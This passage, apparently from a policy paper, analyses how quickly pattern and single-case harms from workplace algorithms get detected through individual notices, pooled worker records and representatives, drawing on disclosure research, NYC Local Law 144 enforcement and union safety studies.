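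Large numbers may also help less than the formula implies. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argues that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not voluntarily act for their common interest, even if all of them would gain, because each member gets the benefit whether or not they helped. His later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), adds that a member who acts alone gets a tenth of the resulting benefit in a group of ten identical members, and a millionth in a group of a million. If each person's chance of reporting falls in proportion to the size of the group, a larger group is no more likely to produce a report. With 100,000 people and a one in 100,000 chance each, the expected number of reports is still one and the chance of at least one is still 63%.

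Olson's argument applies much better to pattern harm than to single-case harm. Marta complains to save her own job, so she has a reason to do it whatever her colleagues do. An older picker who spends his evenings collecting other people's notices does all the work and shares the benefit with 79 others. He might do it anyway if he has much more to lose than they do, since Olson allows that the member with the most to gain may act alone. Otherwise, a large group needs what Olson calls selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Unions have used compulsory membership. In works councils, a few elected people do the comparing instead, usually in paid time.

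The council's few readers are also much more likely to respond. By the same formula, nine members with r at 90% and q at 30% would have a 94% chance of making at least one report. But their judgements are hardly independent, because they read the same table in the same meeting and may all defer to the one colleague who is good with figures.

### How long a pattern harm takes to show

A hypothetical staffing platform uses software to accept or reject workers' applications for shifts. It accepts 30% of applications from men and 24% from women, so the women's rate is four-fifths of the men's. Under American federal guidelines, any lower ratio generally counts as evidence of discrimination in hiring. A rejected woman learns almost nothing about this gap from her notice, because the software also rejects 70% of men's applications.

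To tell a gap of this size from chance, somebody needs about 856 decisions on men and as many on women. A standard formula gives the number per group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ (0.30 − 0.24)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, so the test gives a false alarm one time in 20 if there is no gap. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, so the test detects a gap of this size four times in five. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the gap.

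If the platform makes 500 decisions a week on each group, a representative with the full logs has enough decisions to compare the groups after 1.7 weeks. If workers pool their own records, as some gig workers have tried to do, and gather 5% of the total, they collect only 25 decisions per group a week and need about 34 weeks. After the first week, the full logs would show a lower rate for women about 98% of the time. The pooled records would show one roughly two-thirds of the time, compared with about half by chance alone.

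This kind of pool is close to useless in a smaller workplace. Five per cent of the warehouse staff would be four workers over 55 and 16 others, and each group would contain an average of 0.6 flags.

Workers can do better by pooling complaints, if they know enough about the people who did not complain. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare a group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone the system affects. In the warehouse, workers over 55 are 20% of the staff but 50% of those with a flag. If everyone with a flag complained, older workers' share of the complaints would be 2.5 times their share of the staff. Some groups complain more readily than others, so the method divides this ratio by the largest plausible difference in willingness to complain. If older workers report their flags at most 1.25 times as readily as the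 average worker, their risk of a flag is at least twice the average (2.5 ÷ 1.25).

This can work quickly. Dai and colleagues tested the method on 2021 US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. Their tests, which allow for repeated checks as reports come in, flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the test and the threshold. That is far fewer than 856, but the conditions were unusually good. Young men were more than three times as common among the reports as among vaccinated people, one national database received all the reports, and doctors and manufacturers had to submit some of them. Somebody also had to suspect myocarditis before running the test.

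The method depends on an assumption about who complains, which nobody can check from the complaints alone. If older pickers blame themselves and report their flags half as often as their colleagues, their share of the complaints falls from 50% to 33%, and the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.7. Workers would also need the age profile of the workforce, which they may have to get from the employer or the works council. A bare count of complaints can mislead. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) makes this point about databases of AI incidents drawn from the news, where a rising count may only reflect growing media interest.

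### How long a single-case harm takes to show

The order reverses when people can recognise the harm from their own case. Once a week, the staffing platform's software confuses a worker with somebody else and wrongly locks them out of their account. The worker gets a notice with the reason, and there is a 30% chance that they report the mistake, perhaps because 60% read the notice and half of those complain. The first complaint comes on average 3.3 weeks after the fault begins (1 ÷ 0.3). Detection time is strictly counted from the first lockout, which makes it a week shorter.

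A works council that reviews the platform's figures every quarter would wait longer, an average of 6.5 weeks if the fault is equally likely to begin at any point in the 13 weeks. Even then, the council may see only totals. If the platform also locks out 40 workers a week for good reasons, the quarterly table shows 533 lockouts, with no sign that 13 were mistakes.

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, draw a similar contrast between two ways for the US Congress to supervise public agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress itself checks a sample of an agency's work for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions and complain, and it steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that Congress has good reason to prefer fire alarms, because they take less of its time and direct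 it to problems that people care about.

A complaint from a locked-out worker reveals a harm sooner than a quarterly review because the worker does not have to wait for a scheduled date. But people complain only about problems they can see, and a woman whose applications succeed 24% of the time sees nothing unusual.

The two pairs do not match exactly, since organised groups can raise alarms too, as when a works council finds an age gap and complains to a regulator. It is also uncertain how well either method works against an operator who knows much more than the people watching. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a disagreement between scholars who expect expert officials to mislead legislators systematically and scholars who think oversight is enough to prevent it. An employer who understands the software far better than the staff do has a similar advantage.

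### Which assumptions change the result

The table shows how long it takes to collect enough decisions on the staffing platform when one assumption changes at a time. Workers pool 5% of the records in every row but the last.

| Change to the example | Representative with full logs | Workers who pool records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 weeks | 34 weeks |
| The gap is 3 points (30% and 27%) | 7.1 weeks | 142 weeks |
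| Women make 50 applications a week, men 500 | 8.9 weeks | 177 weeks |
| The test covers 20 groups | 3.3 weeks | 65 weeks |
| The representative sees the logs once a quarter | 8.2 weeks on average | 34 weeks |
| Workers pool 20% of the records | 1.7 weeks | 8.6 weeks |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the wait for both. A representative rarely knows in advance which group to check, so the row with 20 groups corrects for testing them all. Someone who tests 20 groups at the 5% level should expect one false alarm even if the software treats everybody equally. The usual correction divides the 5% by 20, which raises the number of decisions needed from 856 to 1,628 per group. Testing again every week also raises the chance of a false alarm, and the simple formula does not correct for that.

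The representative's lead almost disappears if two of the assumptions change together. With quarterly access to the logs, the representative waits 8.2 weeks, while workers who pool 20% of the records wait 8.6. That is a lot of records to ask for from people who have no sign yet that anything is wrong. The records would also have to be a random sample. If women join the pool mainly after a rejection and men join regardless, the pool will show a gap whether or not one exists, and more weeks of data will not correct this bias.

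The estimate for the representative depends crucially on access to the logs. Few current laws require employers to count outcomes by group, and employers may not volunteer the figures. In Freeman and Lazear's model, firms share financial information with workers less often than would be best for everyone, because part of the benefit goes to the workers. The model concerns profits, but an employer has at least as much reason not to disclose a gap that could lead to a lawsuit. If the employer also has a month to answer a request, as Adams-Prassl proposes, the 1.7 weeks become about six.

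Someone on the council also has to think of making the right comparison. Freeman and Lazear treat a council as a small sample of the workforce and calculate how often it misrepresents the majority. By the same reasoning, if workers over 55 are a fifth of the staff, a council of nine drawn at random would include none of them 13% of the time. Elections are not random draws, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

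For the wrongful lockouts, which notice reveals the harm sooner depends mainly on how likely a worker is to report it. If the chance is about 15%, the first complaint takes as long on average as the quarterly review. At 5% it takes 20 weeks, and if only 1% of workers read the notice and 1% of those complained, it would take 10,000 weeks. A council that reviewed the figures every month would wait 2.2 weeks on average, less than the 3.3 weeks for a complaint. The council would still need more detail than totals provide, such as a list of the lockouts that the platform later reversed.

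Individual notice can also shorten the council's search. A council testing 20 groups needs 3.3 weeks of full logs, but if several women have complained about rejections, it can test that one suspicion with 1.7 weeks. In the warehouse, the two older pickers complained in May and the council read the table in July. If the council had had a right to ask for the figures early, it could have checked the flags by age two months sooner.

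## Do people read individual notices and act on them?

Hardly anyone reads a notice that arrives before something has gone wrong. People respond much better to a notice that concerns their own loss and gives them something to check. Most of the evidence comes from consumer law, where researchers have decades of disclosures to study. New York City's law on hiring tools has one of the longest records of any AI law, and it has produced almost no complaints. Applicants may not have read their notices, but many probably never got one, and complaints had trouble reaching the department in charge.

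### Terms and privacy policies

Surveys are a poor way to find out whether people read contracts, because people may claim to read more than they do. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) therefore used browsing records to follow 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers for retail software opened the licence agreement, and most of those who did left too soon to have read more than a small part of it.

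At that rate, on average, fewer than one of the 400 workers in the invented warehouse would read a notice. The earlier calculation assumed that 1% of people read notices. If only 0.1% or 0.2% do, the chance of at least one report among 10,000 people falls from 63% to about 10% or 18%, respectively.

The shoppers had to look for the licence, which might explain some of this. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) presented the documents during sign-up. They asked 543 university students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About 74% chose a quick sign-up that skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which takes about half an hour to read. Students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, which take at least a quarter of an hour. Those terms let NameDrop share users' data with their employers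 and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. About 98% of the students missed these clauses.

Students in a university study may reasonably have assumed that nothing they agreed to would count, so the experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are when something is at stake. *"I agree to the terms and conditions"* (Steinfeld, 2016), an eye-tracking experiment, found that layout also matters. Participants read a privacy policy fairly carefully when it appeared on the screen by default, but most skipped it when they could agree without opening it.

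Skipping notices is also sensible, because reading them all would take too long. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, McDonald and Cranor (2008) estimated that an American who read the policy of every website they visited would spend about 244 hours a year doing so. A worker who ignores a page in the staff app in January is making a similar judgement about a much shorter text.

Shorter and plainer notices are the usual remedy. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested them in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, using an online survey that asked highly personal questions about sexual behaviour. Respondents saw different versions of the privacy notice. Some versions followed recommended simplification techniques, and one put the most alarming practices in a warning box. The techniques made little or no difference to how well people understood the notice, how much they disclosed or what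 privacy they expected. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on better wording alone, because the respondents had an immediate reason to care who would see their answers. It is weaker evidence about notices sent after a harm, because the respondents had not been harmed.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider drew the broadest conclusion from such results, arguing that disclosure is among the most common and least successful forms of regulation, whether the subject is mortgages, medical consent or privacy. They made the argument in the article *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and expanded it into the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014).

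They argue that disclosure depends on a long chain of people who each have to do something difficult. Lawmakers have to work out what people need to know and describe it in a rule. Companies have to interpret the rule and produce something readable, often against their own interest. Recipients then have to notice the document, read it, understand it, and use it to make a better decision. Many lack the literacy or numeracy for this, and many would rather not make the decision at all. A disclosure can fail at any of these points, so improving one of them usually achieves little.

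Giving people more information does not solve the problem, because the amount of information is part of the problem. A full disclosure is too long to absorb, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the overload effect. Even a short one competes with all the other disclosures a person receives in a day, which they call the accumulation effect. Simplifying a disclosure reduces overload but not accumulation. An AI notice in a staff app would still compete with notices about the fire drill, the pension update and the data protection policy.

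They also explain why lawmakers keep requiring disclosure. It costs the government almost nothing, and it appeals both to people who trust markets and to people who want to protect consumers. After passing a disclosure law, legislators can feel that they have dealt with the problem and never write a law that would have worked better.

The argument is strong where disclosure is supposed to improve everybody's choices. If 99% of borrowers don't read the terms, those borrowers choose no better than before. Detecting a harm takes fewer readers, because one person who reads, understands and speaks up can do it for everybody else. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's chain still has to hold for that person, but not for the others.

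### Can a few readers be enough?

Economists have an older argument that a minority of readers can protect the majority. In *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979), Schwartz and Wilde argue that a seller who cannot tell careful shoppers from careless ones has to offer both the same terms. If enough shoppers compare terms, sellers compete for their business by offering better ones, and shoppers who read nothing get them too.

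Bakos and colleagues tested whether the few customers who read the terms can push sellers to improve them, and concluded that one or two readers in 1,000 are too few to do so in the software market. A seller would lose almost nothing by keeping a bad clause. This pressure also depends on customers being able to go elsewhere. An order picker who dislikes the warehouse's software can look for another job, but the next warehouse may well use the same product.

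A single reader can still expose something without affecting sales. The software company PC Pitstop once hid a clause in its licence that promised a reward to anyone who wrote to a particular address. The first person wrote after four months and more than 3,000 downloads, and the company paid them $1,000. In March 2023 the video-call company Zoom added a clause to its terms that appeared to let it train AI on customers' data. A technology website drew attention to the clause in August, and Zoom changed the terms within days.

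So a document that almost nobody reads can still reveal a problem if it reaches enough people and several months pass. But these readers found a problem that was in the text, and pattern harms usually don't appear there.

### Notices that people act on

Letter grades for restaurants are the most famous success of consumer disclosure, although part of that success has not held up. From January 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County began to display an A, B or C from their latest hygiene inspection in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared restaurants and hospital records before and after the change. It found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

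Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the last of these results with better hospital data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found the same apparent effect in other southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. Ho's earlier article *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, and that in New York a good score did little to predict how clean a restaurant would be at a later inspection.

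The effect on illness is therefore doubtful. Customers may still have responded to the cards, since the 2019 challenge was to the health result. Even if they did, it was an inspector, not the diners, who found the dirt in the kitchen, and diners learned of it from the card. Restaurant grades are evidence about correction, because they show how the public can put pressure on a business once somebody else has recognised a harm.

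Breach notices are similar in this respect. When criminals steal customers' data, American state laws require the company to tell the people concerned, who usually have no other way of knowing. States adopted these laws at different times, and Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used this variation and reports of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to estimate the laws' effect. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1% on average. This modest reduction may have come from people protecting their accounts, or from companies improving their security to avoid the embarrassment of sending the letters.

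A RAND survey suggests that people do act on the letters. In *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information*, Ablon, Heaton, Lavery and Romanosky (2016) found that 26% of American adults remembered receiving a breach notice in the previous year. Among those offered free credit monitoring, 62% accepted, a far higher rate than one or two in 1,000. Some of the difference is due to the survey method, because people who threw the letter away unread would mostly not remember getting it. Of the people who remembered a notice, 44% had already heard of the breach from another source, so the letter gave them confirmation and an offer of help.

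Marta's second notice most closely resembles the adverse-action notice in American credit law. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender who refuses somebody because of a credit report has to tell them so and name the agency that supplied it. The person then has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute any errors, which the agency normally has 30 days to investigate. An employer must give an applicant a copy before rejecting them because of such a report, so that the applicant has a chance to point out, for example, that a criminal record in it belongs to somebody else.

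People can find errors when they check their credit reports. In a 2012 study for Congress, the Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 consumers review their reports. About 26% identified and disputed at least one error that might matter to a lender. The credit reporting agencies changed the reports of 21% of all participants, and 13% had their credit score change. Participants had help from a member of the research team and were not checking because they had been refused credit. The study therefore measures how many errors people can recognise when they look, but not how many people would look unprompted.

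The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012) helps with the second question. Fewer than one in five consumers obtained their report in a year, but credit reporting agencies received about 8 million contacts from people disputing something in 2011. Not all of these people had recently received an adverse-action notice, since people also check their files for other reasons, such as preparing to apply for a mortgage. Even so, no licence agreement has had a response on this scale.

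Unlike the licence agreement, the breach letter and the credit notice each follow an event that has already affected the reader, concern the reader's own data, and come with an obvious next step that is free and takes minutes. The credit notice also directs readers to a record they can compare with what they remember, and to an office that has to answer. In *Full Disclosure*, a comparison of American disclosure policies, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) came to a compatible conclusion, that disclosure works best when the information fits into decisions people are already making, such as whether to enter a restaurant.

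Length seems to matter less than these features. People who have just been refused a mortgage read their credit reports, even though the reports are long and badly laid out.

Marta's first notice, in January, is like the licence agreement, and her second is like the credit notice. The consumer evidence suggests she would probably ignore the first and act on the second. Even a notice like the second would do little to help the older pickers, because their records are accurate and they would have nothing to dispute.

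### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City combined individual notice with published audit results. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that employers use to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, post a summary of the audit on its website, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

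The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, or how highly it scores them. It divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. Local Law 144 does not forbid a ratio below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold in the federal guidelines. In principle, the public can use the audit's figures to detect a pattern harm, and the notice tells each applicant when to look for them. Neither would have revealed the warehouse's age gap, because the audits do not cover age and the law does not cover dismissals.

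The notice must identify the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses. According to slides that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) prepared for the audit industry, a candidate can also ask in writing what data the tool uses and where they come from, and the employer should answer within 30 days. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) also describes a right to opt out by asking for another selection process. However, the employer does not have to offer one unless a different law requires it, for example for a disabled applicant.

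Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, made the best-known early check of whether employers obeyed. In October and November 2023 they had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, with up to 30 minutes for each site. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers with open jobs in the city had published 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

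Even students with an hour's training struggled to find the documents. They clicked through an average of 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit report, and often gave up. Some employers put the documents in the website's footer, others in a list of frequently asked questions or among diversity statements and privacy policies. Only 31% of the documents that the students took for audit reports actually were. The real reports contained tables of ratios with little explanation. Only three of the notices mentioned what types of data the tool collected.

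### Why a missing notice did not prove a violation

Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate a compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of them had to comply. If so, these figures don't show a rate of 3% or 5%.

The city's rules apply to a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of a human. Coverage therefore depends on how the employer uses the tool, which applicants can't see. If two companies rented the same software, and one told its recruiters to treat the score as the main factor while the other told them to treat it as one factor among several, only the first would have to notify applicants.

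An employer without a notice on its website might therefore be breaking the law, or it might not use such a tool. It might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool falls outside the definition. It might also email the notice to people after they apply, which the law allows but the students could not observe because they did not submit applications. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

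The sample consisted mainly of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it was skewed towards professional jobs, and a survey of warehouses or supermarkets might have produced different results. The search also took place four months after the law took effect, when the market for auditors was new.

Later counts found more audits, but the basic problem remained. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit that was public as of early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had a public audit. The paper contrasts this with an industry estimate that over 98% of those companies use hiring software, but the law may not cover much of that software because it may only store and sort applications.

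The published audits probably also show better results than the unpublished ones. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Employers have good reason to withhold a bad audit, because the fine for not posting is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a bad ratio on a public website could help somebody win a discrimination case. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

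This weakens the law most where it could have helped most to detect harmful tools. An employer with such a tool can keep its figures private by deciding that the law does not apply. Applicants have no way to check, and they seldom have a union or works council to ask on their behalf.

### Very few complaints

The city relied on complaints to find violations. In September 2024, more than a year after the law took effect, a spokesperson told the Columbia News Service that the city had received none (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). In June 2025, Commissioner Mayuga told the city council that the department still had not received a significant number. She said it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

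In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the review found that the department had received very few complaints about hiring tools and had not checked whether its complaint system was picking them up.

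The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general information line, and posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls went to the wrong place and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The online form also had no explicit instructions for such complaints.

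A rate of 75% is too low to explain why the department received so few complaints. If three complaints in four go astray, people make about four for each one that arrives. Even if the department had received ten, people would have made only about 40, which is tiny for two years of job applications in a city of more than eight million people. People probably never made most of the missing complaints.

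The Comptroller also repeated one of the department's checks. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. All 32 companies had published an audit, which is how the department knew of them, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that had published nothing. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, in 100 Percent Bronx's *Office of the New York State Comptroller* (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations by employers that did not disclose their use of AI.

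A lack of complaints is poor evidence that people ignore notices, because a complaint can fail to arrive for several reasons. The employer may never send the notice, the applicant may not read it, or the city may lose the complaint. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 applicants have something to complain about, 10% of them get a notice, 10% of those read it, 2% of the readers complain, and a quarter of the complaints reach the department that handles them. The department receives five. If it repaired its telephone line so that every complaint got through, it would receive 20. If instead every employer sent the notice, or everyone who got a notice read it, the department would receive 50.

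The five alone do not show which problem to fix. The Comptroller's test calls measured the losses on the telephone line. The students' search gives a rough idea of how rarely notices appear in public, though it is unclear who must give one. Nobody seems to have measured how many applicants read the notices that employers did send, so the evidence from Local Law 144 can neither confirm nor refute the research on licence agreements.

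Two features of Local Law 144 would keep complaints low even if people read every notice. An applicant who gets no notice has no reason to think a tool was involved, and so no reason to complain that the notice is missing. An applicant who does get one still can't tell whether the tool treated them fairly. As the journalist Hilke Schellmann told the Columbia News Service, applicants get a rejection or hear nothing, and don't know why. The law doesn't require an explanation after a rejection, and that explanation is what makes the credit notice work.

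### Changes in 2026

The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and one in part. It agreed to publish clearer instructions, train staff to route complaints and track each complaint until it is closed. But, as Timko and Schmidt report, it declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. The accepted changes should mean that fewer complaints get lost, but they do little about notices that employers never send.

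A new commissioner, Samuel Levine, took over at the start of 2026 with more money and a more aggressive approach. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), he told the council in May that the department could now employ up to 561 people, the most ever, but had only 409 on staff. He listed cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchises, employment agencies and a used-car dealer, but none about automated hiring. By November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) counted algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities, noted its new research and analytics division, and advised companies to make a list of their hiring tools. An analytics team could in principle look for employers that use a tool and have posted nothing, which no applicant can do.

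The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. If the researchers ask applicants whether they received a notice and whether they read it, the study could fill the largest gap in the evidence.

Other states have continued with individual notice. By mid-June, Illinois had postponed the rules on what its notice must contain, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. Connecticut passed a law, effective October 2027, that requires employers to give applicants and employees a written notice with the tool's name and purpose, the kinds of personal data it analyses and where the data come from. The law does not require a bias audit. Earlier versions of the bill would also have made employers give the main reasons for an adverse decision. The legislature removed that requirement, even though people tend to act on notices that give such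 reasons and mostly ignore the kind the law kept.

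## Do workplaces with representatives find safety hazards sooner?

Most American research finds that unionized workplaces generate more complaints to safety inspectors and get more inspections than comparable workplaces without a union. This suggests that hazards there are found sooner, but the studies can't measure detection time directly because they don't record when each hazard began. It is also hard to tell how much of the difference comes from what unions know rather than from the protection and bargaining power they give their members.

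Workplace safety is a useful comparison for AI because individuals and representatives both have rights to information. In the United States, employers must label dangerous chemicals, train workers to handle them and let any worker see the workplace injury log. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces these rules. It advises workers to raise a problem with a manager or safety committee first, but they or their representatives can ask for an inspection at any time. A workers' representative may also accompany the inspector. British representatives have broader powers. Since 1978, unions that an employer recognises have had the right to appoint safety representatives, who can investigate complaints and inspect the workplace every three months.

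Complaints, inspections and violations measure detection. A complaint means somebody recognised a possible hazard and reported it, an inspection means an official looked, and a violation means the official found a breach of the rules. Injuries and deaths measure prevention, which also depends on whether the employer removes the hazard.

### How rarely workers complain

According to OSHA's *2024 Enforcement Summary*, just over half of the agency's 34,625 inspections that year followed a complaint, an injury, a referral or a similar prompt. The agency scheduled the rest itself. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* compared complaints under the federal wage and safety laws with how well employers obeyed those laws. Complaint rates varied greatly between industries, and compliance explained a fairly small part of the variation, which limits how well complaints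 can direct inspectors to the worst workplaces. Weil and Pyles (2005), in *Why Complain?*, estimated about 130 violations of the overtime rules for every complaint.

In a recent survey of retail and food service workers, *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026) found that 38% had experienced a violation of labour standards, such as unpaid overtime. Of these, 26.5% complained, mostly to management, and just 1.4% reported the violation to a state or federal agency. Workers in unions were about eight times as likely to complain to the government, but eight times 1.4% is still only about 11%.

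Unpaid overtime is mostly a single-case harm, since workers can compare their payslip with the hours they remember. If only a quarter of workers with unpaid overtime complain to anyone, the earlier assumption that half of the locked-out workers who read their notice would complain looks optimistic. But an account lockout is harder to ignore than a short payslip and harms the worker more.

*Individual Rights and Collective Agents* (Weil 2004) explains workers' silence with a simple model in which they complain when the benefit to themselves outweighs the effort of learning their rights and the procedure, and the risk of retaliation. Because they don't count the benefit to their colleagues, they tolerate worse conditions before complaining than someone who considered the harm to everyone would.

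Suppose fumes in a workshop of 20 people reach the legal limit and then rise by one unit each week. Removing each excess unit is worth $10 to each worker, and complaining costs $200. A worker acting alone complains after 20 weeks, when the benefit to that worker reaches $200. A representative who counts the losses of all 20 workers complains after one week. If a representative instead halved the worker's cost of complaining by providing information and protection, the worker would complain after ten weeks. The figures are invented, but they illustrate two ways a representative can shorten detection time, by acting for everyone and by making complaints cheaper.

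### Do unions bring in inspectors?

*Enforcing OSHA* (Weil, 1991), the best-known early study, compared union and non-union manufacturing plants using inspection records from 1985. The union plants were much more likely to be inspected, and to have a workers' representative present during the inspection. They also received more citations and higher penalties. But workers in dangerous plants may be more likely to form unions, and inspectors may visit dangerous plants more often whether or not there is a union. A comparison of plants in a single year cannot separate these explanations from the effect of the union itself.

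*Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement* (Sojourner and Yang, 2020) dealt with this by studying close elections. American workers usually gain a union by majority vote. A workplace where 51% voted for a union should be much like one where 49% did, except that the first gets a union. This comparison is called a regression-discontinuity design because it tests for a sudden jump in the outcome at the 50% line. The study applied it to 31,052 private workplaces that held elections between 1985 and 2009.

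They estimated that a union victory led to 7.2 more inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces, compared with an average of 30. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 13.9. The whole increase came from inspections that followed complaints. OSHA's scheduled inspections did not increase, which makes it less likely that the increase occurred because union workplaces were more dangerous. A union victory also raised by about 27 percentage points the chance that a union representative attended an inspection.

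Inspectors also cited about 2.2 more violations a year per 100 workplaces after a union victory, while the share of inspections that found any violation stayed the same. This is good evidence that the extra complaints were about as sound as the others, because that share should have fallen if unions had mostly added baseless complaints.

The distribution of vote shares jumped suspiciously at 50%, probably because unions and managers sometimes influenced the final count through legal challenges. Sojourner and Yang adjusted for each workplace's record before the election and repeated the analysis without the closest elections, and the findings were similar. However, the increase in enforcement appeared only where the union won with 50% to 55% of the vote. Sojourner and Yang suggest that unions with stronger support may have other ways to improve safety, but the pattern could also mean that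 the effect is less general than the average implies.

The average wait for an inspector falls only modestly, from about 33 years at 30 inspections per 1,000 workplaces a year to about 27 years at 37.2. Workplaces with an obvious hazard presumably wait much less, and unions can take problems to the employer without involving OSHA. If a complaint doesn't meet the criteria for an inspection, OSHA contacts the employer by phone or in writing and asks for a response, according to its *Field Operations Manual*. Inspection records therefore omit some of the hazards that workers and unions detect.

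However, safety complaints can rise before workers elect a union and fall afterwards. *Labor Unions and Occupational Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2017) followed manufacturing plants before and after union elections held between 1999 and 2010. Where the union won, the inspection rate rose before the vote, then fell from 18.1% in the year before it to 9.8% in the year after. Complaints accounted for nearly all of both the rise and the fall. They also led to more citations, which indicates that many had substance. Plants where the union lost showed a similar but weaker pattern.

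So complaints peaked before the workers had an official representative. Organisers may have told workers about their rights or encouraged complaints to win support, or a hazard may have prompted both the complaints and the election. In any of these cases, workers who were talking to each other about their conditions could report hazards without a certified union. This is compatible with Sojourner and Yang's result, which comes from comparing workplaces where the union won the vote with workplaces where it lost, over many years afterwards.

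Unions may also complain to put pressure on an employer. The Los Angeles Times (1995) examined inspections at the telephone company Pacific Bell and found that over half of the cases arose during contract talks. Two-thirds of the inspections found no violation. A local union president replied that the company usually fixed the problem before the inspector arrived. If so, some of the complaints that look baseless in the records led the company to fix a real hazard. Nationally, strategic complaints can explain only a small part of enforcement, because GAO's *OSHA Inspections* (2000), a report for Congress, found that workplaces with labour unrest made up about 2% of inspections.

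Construction is an exception to the general pattern. ILEPI's *Unions and Construction Health and Safety* (2021), an Illinois think tank's study of more than 37,000 inspections in 2019, found that inspections of non-union sites were more likely to have been triggered by complaints. Union sites were 19% less likely to have a violation. They may have had fewer hazards to complain about, or their unions may have settled problems on site. The comparison doesn't show which, so a low number of complaints is hard to interpret.

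### Injuries and deaths

Donado (2013) notes in *Why Do Unionized Workers Have More Nonfatal Occupational Injuries?* that most studies find more non-fatal injuries among unionised workers, although unions might be expected to reduce accidents if they help to find hazards. Workers in dangerous jobs may be more likely to unionise, and union members may report injuries that other workers don't. Unions may also win higher wages that lead employers to spend less on safety.

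*Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) examines the reporting problem by comparing injuries in American underground coal mines from 1993 to 2010, using 2,635 mines for most of the analysis. A strained back is easy to leave out of the records, an amputation or fracture is harder to hide, and a death is almost impossible. If non-union mines underreport, union mines should look worst relative to them on minor injuries and best on deaths.

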